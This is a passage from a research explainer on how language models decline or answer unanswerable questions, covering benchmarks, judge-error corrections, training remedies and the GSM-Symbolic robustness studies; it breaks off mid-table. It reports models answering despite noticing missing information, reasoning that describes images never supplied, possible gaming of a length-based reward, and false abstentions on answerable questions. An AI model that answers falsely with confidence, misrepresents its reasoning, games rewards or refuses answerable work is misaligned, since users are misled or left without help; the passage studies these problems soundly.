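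Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, point out that the criterion, c, includes every bias in the response, such as a preference for one answer word. They asked models whether using a tool was wise and then reversed the wording, so that "No" meant using it. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for "No". Similarly, a model might avoid the option "I abstain from answering" because of how it is worded, and c would then overstate the model's willingness to answer in ordinary conversation. The criterion also depends on the mix of items, so values of c from different benchmarks are not comparable.

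### What an abstention meant on the Arctic questions

The models tested in ArcticAbstain did not receive the research papers and had to answer from memory and general reasoning. A model that doesn't know how a particular seabird population changed has good reason to decline, whether or not the correct figure is among the options. Wilcox and colleagues count declining as false abstention when the correct answer is present, although the model may simply not know it. Their single abstention option makes this problem worse because it covers both "I don't know" and "none of these is correct".

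Other evidence makes it plausible that Astra abstained because it did not know the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all had a correct option and let them decline to answer. It linked their abstentions to their confidence in the answer, even after accounting for question difficulty. Astra's published scores fit this account. They imply that when the correct answer was available and Astra chose an answer, it was right about 92% of the time. Sol almost always chose an answer and was right about 58% of the time. Astra's high abstention rate therefore looks more like caution than indiscriminate refusal.

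When the correct answer was missing, Astra chose a wrong option in 25.9% of responses, compared with about 3% when the correct answer was there. It must have given false answers to many questions it had answered correctly when the right option was available, so ignorance doesn't explain these errors. Astra may have been picking the most plausible option in each list rather than recalling the finding, and so picked the next best option when the best was removed.

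Giving the models the relevant paper would make the test much easier to interpret, because they could check it and would have no need to answer "I don't know." If the aim is to test memory, separate options for "I don't know" and "none of these is correct" would help.

The questions may also contain errors. Language models wrote and checked them, no expert in Arctic science reviewed even a sample, and Wilcox and colleagues say the error rate is unknown. A model gets marked down for a correct answer if it chooses a replacement option that is actually true, and for a reasonable response if it abstains when the supposedly correct answer is false. Both mistakes would tend to make the paired shift too small, but they would have to be very common to explain the low average. If one pair in ten were faulty and had no shift, a true shift of 12 points would still appear as 10.8.

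Results for a missing correct option may also not carry over to other kinds of unanswerable question. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal states of a model that answers questions about images, which made it more likely to abstain. The method worked best when the image didn't fit the question or the question didn't fit the options, and less well when the correct answer was missing from the options.

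### Partial answers, hedges and denials

In a multiple-choice test, a program can count the abstentions. In ordinary conversation the tenant might ask for the deposit and get any of these replies:

- "The lease does not mention a deposit."
- "The lease does not mention a deposit, but it is probably $1,400."
- "$1,400, though you should check with the landlord."
- "There is no deposit."

Only the first reply is an abstention under every reasonable definition. Kirichenko and colleagues use a broad definition that includes uncertainty, caveats and answers to only part of a question, so the second and third replies could also count. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) similarly instructs its model judge not to count a response as an abstention if it answers directly without uncertainty or caveats. *Jagged Judges* (2026) instead scores hedging separately from refusal,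 and its yes-or-no test for refusal counts a response that fulfils part of a request as compliance.

The broad definition is a poor fit for the third reply, because a tenant who reads "$1,400" will probably remember the number and forget the caveat. The definition can also distort the paired shift. Suppose the example model added "check with the landlord" to 30% of its definite answers, whether or not the lease stated the deposit. Counting those answers as abstentions would raise its false abstention rate from 20% to 44% and its recall from 60% to 72%. The paired shift would fall from 40 to 28 points, even though the model was just as good at telling the two kinds of lease apart.

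Answering "There is no deposit" or "There is no garage" goes beyond what the lease shows. Thakur and colleagues call this kind of answer a *premise denial* and count it separately from both abstentions and attempted answers. One of their questions was about copper horse armour, but the documents available to the models were too old to mention it. Qwen3 32B replied that this was not a recognised item and would therefore provide no protection, when it actually provides four armour points.

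Some of Thakur and colleagues' conclusions depended on how they counted premise denials. When they counted these denials as abstentions, searching the documents still made models abstain more often, but the findings about reasoning and release date changed. Without a search, having the same model reason before answering often replaced an admission of ignorance with a denial, so a broader definition of abstention would hide much of the difference that reasoning made.

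Agents can also stop without saying why. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure even if the agent does no harm, because the user learns nothing about the problem. This rule matters most for Kimi K2.5, which stopped silently in 37.6% of the runs where it should have abstained. Its paired accuracy is 33.5% under the rule and would be 57.6% if silence counted as abstention. A tester who records silence, hedges and denials separately can recalculate the scores under either rule.

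### When the judge makes mistakes

For open-ended responses, testers often rely on a model judge to classify each reply, and its errors can bias the rates in a predictable way. Let q₁ be the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises, and q₀ the share of other responses that it correctly rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship between the true rate θ and the rate p that the judge reports:

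p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example of a judge that misses 10% of the positive cases (q₁ = 0.9) and wrongly accepts 30% of the negative ones (q₀ = 0.7). If this judge scored the model on the 100 pairs of leases, it would measure a false abstention rate of 42% instead of 20% and an abstention recall of 66% instead of 60%. The paired shift would fall from 40 to 24 points. If the judge's error rates are the same on both versions, the measured shift is the true shift multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0.6 here.

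If the tester knows q₁ and q₀, solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

It converts 42% and 66% back to the true rates of 20% and 60%. In practice, the tester has to estimate q₁ and q₀ by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of responses. The judge used by Kirichenko and colleagues agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but overall accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge misses abstentions or counts too many. The three judges used by Pramono and colleagues were unanimous in at least 88.3% of cases on every task, but judges can agree on the same mistake.

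False alarms distort the measured abstention rate most when abstentions are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It estimated that the judge recognised 87.1% of real matches and correctly rejected 96.8% of other pairs. If a judge of abstentions had the same error rates, it would wrongly count 3.2% of answers as abstentions for a model that never abstained. That is higher than Sol's abstention rate even when the correct answer was missing. ArcticAbstain avoided this problem because its models chose from a list.

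*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction magnifies errors in q₁ and q₀ when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. The correction can also create a false difference between two models if the judge recognises one model's abstentions more reliably than the other's.

The same problem can arise between the two versions of a question. The judge in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* receives a label showing whether the model should have abstained. If such a label makes a judge more likely to count an ambiguous reply as an abstention, it will do so mainly on the unanswerable versions and make the paired shift too large. The tester can guard against this by hiding the label and comparing the judge's decisions with human judgments separately for each model and each version.

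## Why models answer when they should decline

A model may fail to detect that information is missing, or it may detect this and answer anyway. Counting false answers doesn't distinguish the two faults, and an instruction that fixes one may do little for the other. Training also matters, because most of it rewards right answers but not a justified "I don't know".

### Twenty datasets and twenty models

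To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more by deleting the context from maths and science questions. The benchmark has over 35,000 questions, some of them answerable. One unanswerable question gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Others are about matters of opinion or facts that have changed since the model's training.

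Researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Abstention recall was almost perfect on one set of questions nobody can answer, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with details missing. Model size made almost no difference on average. The Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the one with 8 billion.

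Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Abstention fell even on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. They also varied how long one of the reasoning models, s1.1, could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text). More reasoning improved its accuracy, but its abstention on maths problems with missing information stayed flat or got worse. More reasoning had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

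The 24% rests on only two pairs of models. Later work supports the direction of the result but not its exact size. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary and reasoning models from six open families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with up to 32 billion parameters. It tests them on samples from AbstentionBench and on maths problems with one value removed. The ordinary models did better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six families, while the reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering. Part of this contrast could come from reasoning models being better at answering, which would widen the gap even if their abstention had not changed.

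The finding about size may not hold everywhere either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five small reasoning models unanswerable maths problems, with a prompt that invited them to reply "I don't know". Abstention rose from 47% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 54% in the 14-billion one, and from 21% in a 7-billion DeepSeek model to 37% in a 14-billion one. Both comparisons cover only one kind of question and a narrow range of sizes, so they don't contradict the flat average across 20 datasets.

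Kirichenko and colleagues also measured how each stage of training affects abstention. They used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The first stage trains the model on examples of good responses, and the second trains it on preferences between responses. The third uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The first two stages improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the first sharply reduced it on questions with missing context, perhaps because the examples contained few such questions. The third stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention overall.

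### What the scoring rewards

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because tests and training reward guessing. Under the usual scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, so any guess that could be right scores higher on average than declining.

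When a test counts only correct answers, a model that guesses can outrank one that declines. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first declines those 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets six more right and scores 76, despite giving 24 false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that score this way, including GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix software.

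Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for errors and stating the rule in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. With a probability p of being right, an answer is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives this average for three levels of confidence.

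| Threshold t | Cost of an error | 20% confident | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

If each error subtracted 1 point, the model that guessed would score 76 − 24 = 52, and the model that declined would still score 70.

The argument has a second part, because models produce false statements even before developers train them to do well on tests. A *base model* has only learned to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues imagine a mixture of true and false statements, half of each, and use the base model's own probabilities to sort them. They prove that

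error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ.

V/E is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching its training text. For birthdays V/E is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. If δ is also small, a model that makes mistakes on 10% of such statements when sorting valid from false will write false ones at least about 20% of the time. Facts with no pattern behind them, like birthdays, are the hardest to sort. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

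A model that always said "I don't know" would make no such errors, so this result doesn't explain why models still guess after later training. That depends on how their answers are scored. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

The incentive argument applies better to a model that is unsure of a fact than to the case of the tenant's missing deposit. Penalizing errors trains a model to decline when its confidence is low, but a model can be highly confident that a deposit equals one month's rent. If every training question has an answer, the model never learns that such an assumption can be wrong. Penalties therefore need to be combined with unanswerable questions on which abstaining is scored as correct.

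### Not noticing, or noticing and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out their steps, so a tester can check those steps for signs that the model detected missing information. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the written reasoning mentioned missing or ambiguous information and, separately, whether the final answer abstained. They tested a Qwen3 model and a DeepSeek model on maths, history, science and medical questions.

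They also trained both models by reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete questions, with a reward for abstaining on the incomplete ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only right answers. In their text, they report that Qwen3 then detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%, but their main results give 69.4% for detection. The table uses the main results for both models and assumes that a model detected the gap whenever it abstained, which held for all 200 abstentions that people checked.

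| Incomplete questions | Did not notice | Noticed and answered anyway | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before training | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek, after training | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3, before training | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3, after training | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |

Before training, both models often answered even though their reasoning mentioned the gap, but more often their reasoning never mentioned it. After training, unmentioned gaps accounted for most of the remaining false answers. With the higher figure for Qwen3, the last row would be 22.2%, 14.2% and 63.6%, and failing to mention the gap would still be the more common fault.

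Mentioning missing information in the reasoning can be weak evidence that the model recognised the problem. A model might write "the deposit isn't stated, but it is normally one month's rent", and a judge could count this as noticing the problem even though the model simply assumed the usual amount.

Liu and colleagues gave models unanswerable problems, such as one that asks for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining ⊗. Sometimes a model made up the missing information and answered, and sometimes it kept reconsidering the problem until it reached the 10,000-token limit. The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model at one of those points correctly replied that it didn't know. It could often also explain what was wrong with the question.

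These results probably overstate how much the models had recognised. Interrupting an attempt many times gives the model many chances to say "I don't know". The request for an explanation also told the model that the question was unanswerable. Interrupting complete problems in the same way would show how often the models wrongly judge a question unanswerable.

Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Answering the Wrong Question* that when a model fails to detect that a question is unanswerable, it answers a slightly different, answerable one. For instance, if asked for the deposit under a lease that doesn't state it, the model might work out what deposit a landlord usually charges.

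One method gives a model only the written reasoning, has it reconstruct the question, and abstains if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. Across nine datasets and four models, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining more often than the best of five other methods in 33 of 36 comparisons. It gives less protection if the reasoning repeats a tenant's question word for word and then uses the rent as the deposit, because the reconstructed question would match the original.

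The missing information can also be an entire file. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that researchers asked GPT-5.1 questions about images without supplying any. In one version nothing indicated that the image was missing, and in the other they told the model to guess. It scored higher in the first version. The questions evidently contained enough clues to earn points without the picture, so replying "I can't see an image" would have lowered the score. The model's reasoning can describe visual details whether or not there was an image, so a reader cannot use it to tell. A tenant who uploads photographs of the lease could check whether the answer depends on them by asking the same question in a new conversation without them.

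### Signals inside the model

Written reasoning is only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model, so several researchers have examined the internal calculations. Liu and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether a question is answerable. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and by the end it exceeded 80% for most of the five models. By then, however, the model may already have written that something was missing, and the probe could be detecting that text rather than a separate judgement.

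Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, avoided this problem by measuring ten open models before they had written anything. They took the highest logit (the score from which a model computes a token's probability) among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention:

Δ = best logit for answering − best logit for abstaining.

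If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

Δ was usually, but not reliably, lower for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher Δ about 81% of the time on average, ranging from 64% for a small Llama model on SQuAD 2.0 to 91% for a Qwen model on questions that need several documents. On average, Δ was zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models leaned towards answering them.

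Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produced this preference. They put an adjustable gate on every part and used training to find which gates mattered. In a typical model, about 5% did. The parts that promoted answering acted mostly in the earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to change the outcome. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B still had a Δ of +3.25 after the later parts had lowered it.

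Even when Nguyen and colleagues amplified the later parts by a factor of 1,000, the rate of false answers hardly changed. Tenfold amplification of the parts that favoured answering, however, almost eliminated false abstentions. A small separate program that used the activity of all these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ, and made 2.5 times fewer false abstentions. The models therefore contained more information about answerability than they used in choosing the first word. The evidence comes mainly from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, although the separate program also helped in models with 27 to 35 billion.

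### Telling the model to check first

The easiest remedy is to tell the model when to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues described the situations that call for abstention in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start). Abstention recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, and precision did not fall much. Gu and colleagues told their two models to check first that all the necessary information was available and to state clearly if it wasn't.

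They compared this with their reinforcement learning and with a more elaborate method, *Judge-Then-Solve*, which trains the model to first audit the question in a separate section and label it answerable or unanswerable. If the label is "unanswerable", the model must stop there and abstain. Training starts with 1,091 worked examples and continues with reinforcement learning. The final answer earns 1 for a correct abstention or a right answer, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on an answerable question. Further rewards require the answer to agree with the label and discourage long reasoning after a missed abstention.

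| Model and remedy | Abstained, information missing | Abstained, information complete | Correct, information complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 18.6% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, instruction | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3, none | 21.1% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3, instruction | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |
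| Qwen3, reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |

The instruction did about as well as reinforcement learning on incomplete questions and needed no training. On complete questions, it caused few false abstentions but lowered accuracy by about 3 points, perhaps because it also required answers in as few tokens as possible. Judge-Then-Solve raised abstention much further in the DeepSeek model, but in Qwen3 abstention was only 6.6 points higher than with the instruction, and false abstentions rose from 1.2% to 5.3%.

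Whether Judge-Then-Solve is worthwhile depends on how often questions lack information. If 100 of 1,000 questions did, it would give Qwen3 about 7 more correct abstentions and 37 more false ones than the instruction would. Gu and colleagues argue that in medicine an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal, so a hospital might accept this exchange. It probably wouldn't suit the tenant, who mostly asks about things in the lease.

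With Judge-Then-Solve, the model abstained over 99% of the time when it noticed a gap. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the method rewards the model for stopping as soon as it writes "unanswerable". Qwen3 still failed to notice the gap in 27.1% of incomplete questions, almost the same as with the instruction (27.2%).

Instructions can also cost more than they did here, as with the Claude Opus 4.7 agent whose false abstentions more than doubled.

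Liu and colleagues tried to use the internal signals without retraining the model. Their system monitors the model's reasoning with a probe and encourages it to abstain when the question seems unanswerable. With this system, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model abstained on 74.3% of unanswerable problems, up from 37.0%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 70.4% to 68.0%. But it gave the correct reason for abstaining on only 62.7% of the unanswerable problems. It abstained on roughly another 12% without correctly identifying what was wrong, which would be little help to a user who wanted to supply the missing fact.

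### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. For comparison, they gave 24 questions to volunteers and analysed the results of 83 participants. The volunteers spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and abstained more reliably than all the reasoning models. The comparison somewhat favours the volunteers, who first saw examples of both kinds of question and chose between two buttons, though the models also received a warning in their prompt that information might be missing.

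The researchers then designed a reward for stopping sooner. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention that information is missing, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

If the model first mentions the missing deposit in sentence 5 and abstains, its reward is 0.625 for a 20-sentence response and about 0.917 for a 6-sentence one. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the mention. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that responses got shorter while the first mention stayed in about the same place or came earlier.

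Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention recall rose by an average of 17.5 points in the detailed results, though the summary gives 14.7%. Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A simpler penalty on total length reduced that accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding only correct answers and correct abstentions reduced it by 2 points and also improved abstention, so shorter reasoning can't explain all of the improvement. Much of it probably came from training on unanswerable questions, which made up about 60% of the examples.

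### Training a model to give up

Some developers use reinforcement learning to train models to weigh guessing against declining. One way is to give a fixed penalty for errors, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty trains the model for a single confidence threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies the reward for "I don't know" and reports that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

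In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c points for a safe fallback such as declining, so trying was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above c. With c = 0.4, standard methods could produce a model that declined everything. A model that solves only 20% of problems earns an average of 0.4 points by declining all of them and 0.2 by attempting all of them. Early training can therefore push it towards declining everywhere, until it makes too few attempts to learn which problems it can solve.

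Their solution replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error).

The logarithm heavily penalizes very low chances of success. Suppose a model declines 99.9% of the time, succeeds 0.1% of the time and never makes an error. With c = 0.4, raising its success rate to 1% adds only about 0.005 to its average reward but 1.38 to the new measure, so the new measure pushes the model much more strongly to start solving problems again.

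Arora and colleagues trained one model with five levels of caution, which the user selects with a sentence in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting of their 4-billion-parameter model reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of problems solved fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the boldest setting attempted every problem, it solved about 21% of them, and the most cautious setting solved about one-seventh fewer.

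These problems were complete but too hard for the model, unlike a question about the deposit in a lease with no deposit clause. The caution carried over to AbstentionBench to some extent, where the average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size. But a model can raise its F1 by declining more often, so the score alone can't show whether the training taught the model to recognise missing information or only made it more cautious.

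## What the tests show about reasoning

Most test results, like a higher abstention score, are ambiguous because different processes inside a model can lead to the same answers. A result is evidence for one process only if the others would probably have produced a different result.

### Four ways to arrive at "60 days"

At least four processes could have produced the tenant's original answer. The model could have recalled 60 days as a familiar notice period, followed a surface cue such as the first number near the word "notice", or worked the answer out from the lease. It could also have worked from the lease while treating every question as answerable.

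The table shows what each process would tend to produce on four tests. In the irrelevant detail test, the tenant adds "The previous tenant gave 90 days' notice" just above the notice clause.

| Process | Question reworded | Notice period changed to 47 days | Irrelevant detail added | Notice clause deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a familiar answer | "60 days" | "60 days" | "60 days" | "60 days" |
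| Follows a surface cue | Usually "60 days" | "47 days" | "90 days" | Another number from the lease |
| Works from the lease | "60 days" | "47 days" | "60 days" | Abstention |
| Works from the lease but always answers | "60 days" | "47 days" | "60 days" | A guess, such as "30 days" |

Rewording the question does little to distinguish the four processes. Changing the number shows whether the model relies on recall, and adding the sentence shows whether it relies on the cue. Only the deletion test distinguishes the last two processes, and a reply of "60 days" on that test could still come from either recall or a lucky guess.

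Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence. For two processes A and B,

odds of A over B after the test = odds before × P(result if A) / P(result if B).

Suppose a model that works from the lease and a model that recalls the figure would each answer the reworded question with "60 days" 95% of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so that answer doesn't change the odds that the model is working from the lease. If the tenant changes the lease to 47 days and the model replies "47 days", the probability of that reply might be 90% for a model that works from the lease and 1% for one that recalls the figure, which would raise the odds 90-fold.

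By this measure, Gemini's perfect scores on language puzzles that were missing a needed example are good evidence that it used outside knowledge. The LeetCode test, in which models still solved the original problem after a key word was changed, gives weaker evidence of recall, because a model that followed the function name would have written the same program. Reasoning that mentions a gap in the problem and then answers anyway fits the last row of the table.

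A model may also use different processes for different questions. Suppose it works out 80 of 100 answers correctly and recalls the other 20. If the tester changes the numbers in all 100 questions, the model scores 80%. A model that works out every answer but makes a mistake one time in five also scores 80%. The tester needs many versions of each question to tell them apart. The first model gets the same 80 questions right and the same 20 wrong in every version, while the second gets each question right in about four versions out of five.

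### New names and numbers in school mathematics

The best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about reasoning from such tests is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test of school mathematics into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 new problems, and tested 25 models. Changing only the names makes an invariance test, and changing the numbers makes a directional one.

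In the full results from Mirzadeh and colleagues, 22 of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. The researchers suggest that current models cannot reason logically, which they define as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

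A model that had only memorised the original answers would get almost none of the new versions right. Gemma 2 got nearly four-fifths of them right, so it must have produced most of its answers some other way. But the claim is about memorised methods, and a model could pass this test by recognising a type of problem and putting the new numbers into a familiar series of steps. Good scores on the test therefore don't refute the claim.

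Mirzadeh and colleagues also pointed to how much the scores varied. They arranged the new problems as 50 tests of 100, and Gemma 2's best and worst scores on these were more than 12 points apart. Chance alone could produce that. If Gemma 2 had a 79.1% probability of solving any problem, independently of the others, its scores would have a standard deviation of

√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) = 4.1 percentage points.

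The actual standard deviation was 3.0 points. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues respond to an earlier statistical critique by arguing that this comparison is based on a mistaken view of reasoning. They say someone who understands a problem should solve every version that differs only in the names, rather than have a 79% chance of solving it, and someone who doesn't understand it should solve none.

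### Eight models out of twenty

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 of the 25 models, all open and none with more than 27 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models. For each model they estimated

log odds of a right answer = a + b × variant + u,

where "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and u is a separate difficulty for each of the 100 templates. The last term is necessary because 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems. They fitted the equation about 2,000 times per model, each time to a random resample of the templates, to see how much b depended on the choice of problems.

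Taken individually, 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant effect. After the Holm correction for the number of tests, the effect remained significant only for phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

That count may understate the effect. In the same results, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. If rises and falls were equally likely and the models were independent, the chance of at least 19 falls would be about 1 in 50,000. But the models were not independent, because all took the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model would tend to drop. A non-significant result also does not show that there was no effect. For Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, the odds of a right answer on a new version could plausibly range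 from 0.14 to 1.81 times the odds on the original.

The original problems may have been easier, because Długosz and colleagues found larger numbers in the new versions. They measured each problem's numerical load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so 44 and 58 give 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4. When they included this measure in the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

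The estimates themselves moved less than this suggests. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the odds ratio went from 0.42 to 0.49, so the new versions were still at a sizeable disadvantage. For Phi-3.5-mini it went from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers may account for more of that model's drop.

#### Four proposed causes

Długosz and colleagues then rewrote the prompt's eight worked examples in several ways. One rewrite used plainer wording, and another listed the given quantities and the target under headings. Two more asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran. The table shows accuracy on the original problems and then on the new versions. The last column is for the simpler Python format.

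| Model | Original format | Plainer wording | Headings | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | 45.0% → 37.0% | 63.0% → 46.0% | 63.0% → 66.6% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 19.0% → 12.0% | 21.0% → 10.9% | 12.0% → 14.5% | 14.0% → 13.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 69.0% → 61.1% | 67.0% → 61.5% | 72.0% → 71.2% | 68.0% → 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 55.0% → 47.4% | 21.0% → 16.6% | 16.0% → 13.2% | 48.0% → 55.1% |

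They propose a different cause for each of these models, and the evidence is strongest for phi-2. When a computer did the arithmetic, phi-2's deficit disappeared and its accuracy on the new versions rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, so it could usually set up the solution but not do the calculations.

The small Gemma's deficit disappeared once the headings spelled out which number belongs to which thing, which suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of this. But the gap closed mainly because accuracy on the originals fell, from 21.0% under the plainer wording to 12.0%. Accuracy on the altered questions rose by only 3.6 points, which makes the headings less convincing as an aid.

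Gemma 2 showed a significant effect only with the original format, which the researchers attribute to patterns learned in training. Its deficit was 7.9 points in that format and 5.5 with plainer wording, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. Llama 3 often gave no answer in the two rewritten prose formats, and the researchers suggest that following an unfamiliar layout interfered with solving the problem. They present all four causes as hypotheses that would have to be checked by examining the models' internal workings.

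The two studies also disagree on some basic figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that Llama 3 scored 74.6% on the new problems both with and without training to follow instructions, although the two versions scored 74% and 61%, respectively, on the originals. In the re-evaluation, the same two models scored 69.9% and 47.4%. One entry in the earlier table may be a copying mistake.

#### One slip in a hundred

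An appendix to the re-evaluation gives the share of problems that each model got either right in all 51 versions, counting the original, or wrong in all 51. The share was 56% for the largest Gemma 2 model, 21% for the 9-billion-parameter one and 16% for phi-2. By the standard of Mirzadeh and colleagues, the share for an ideal reasoner should be close to 100%.

Even a solver who understands every problem but slips in 1% of attempts would get all 51 versions right for only about 60% of the problems (0.99⁵¹). The largest model's 56% is close to that, so its mixed results are compatible with understanding and an occasional slip. Phi-2's results are compatible with understanding only if it slips much more often, as the arithmetic explanation implies. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people make mistakes too but believe, without citing measurements, that such mistakes are very rare on these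 problems.

Changing the names and numbers modestly lowered the scores of many small models from 2024, partly because the new numbers were larger. These drops don't show that models in general lack the ability to reason.

### Five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* has a second test, which Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each problem that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama 3, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

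All 25 models did worse with such a clause than without it, and most did far worse.

| Model | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
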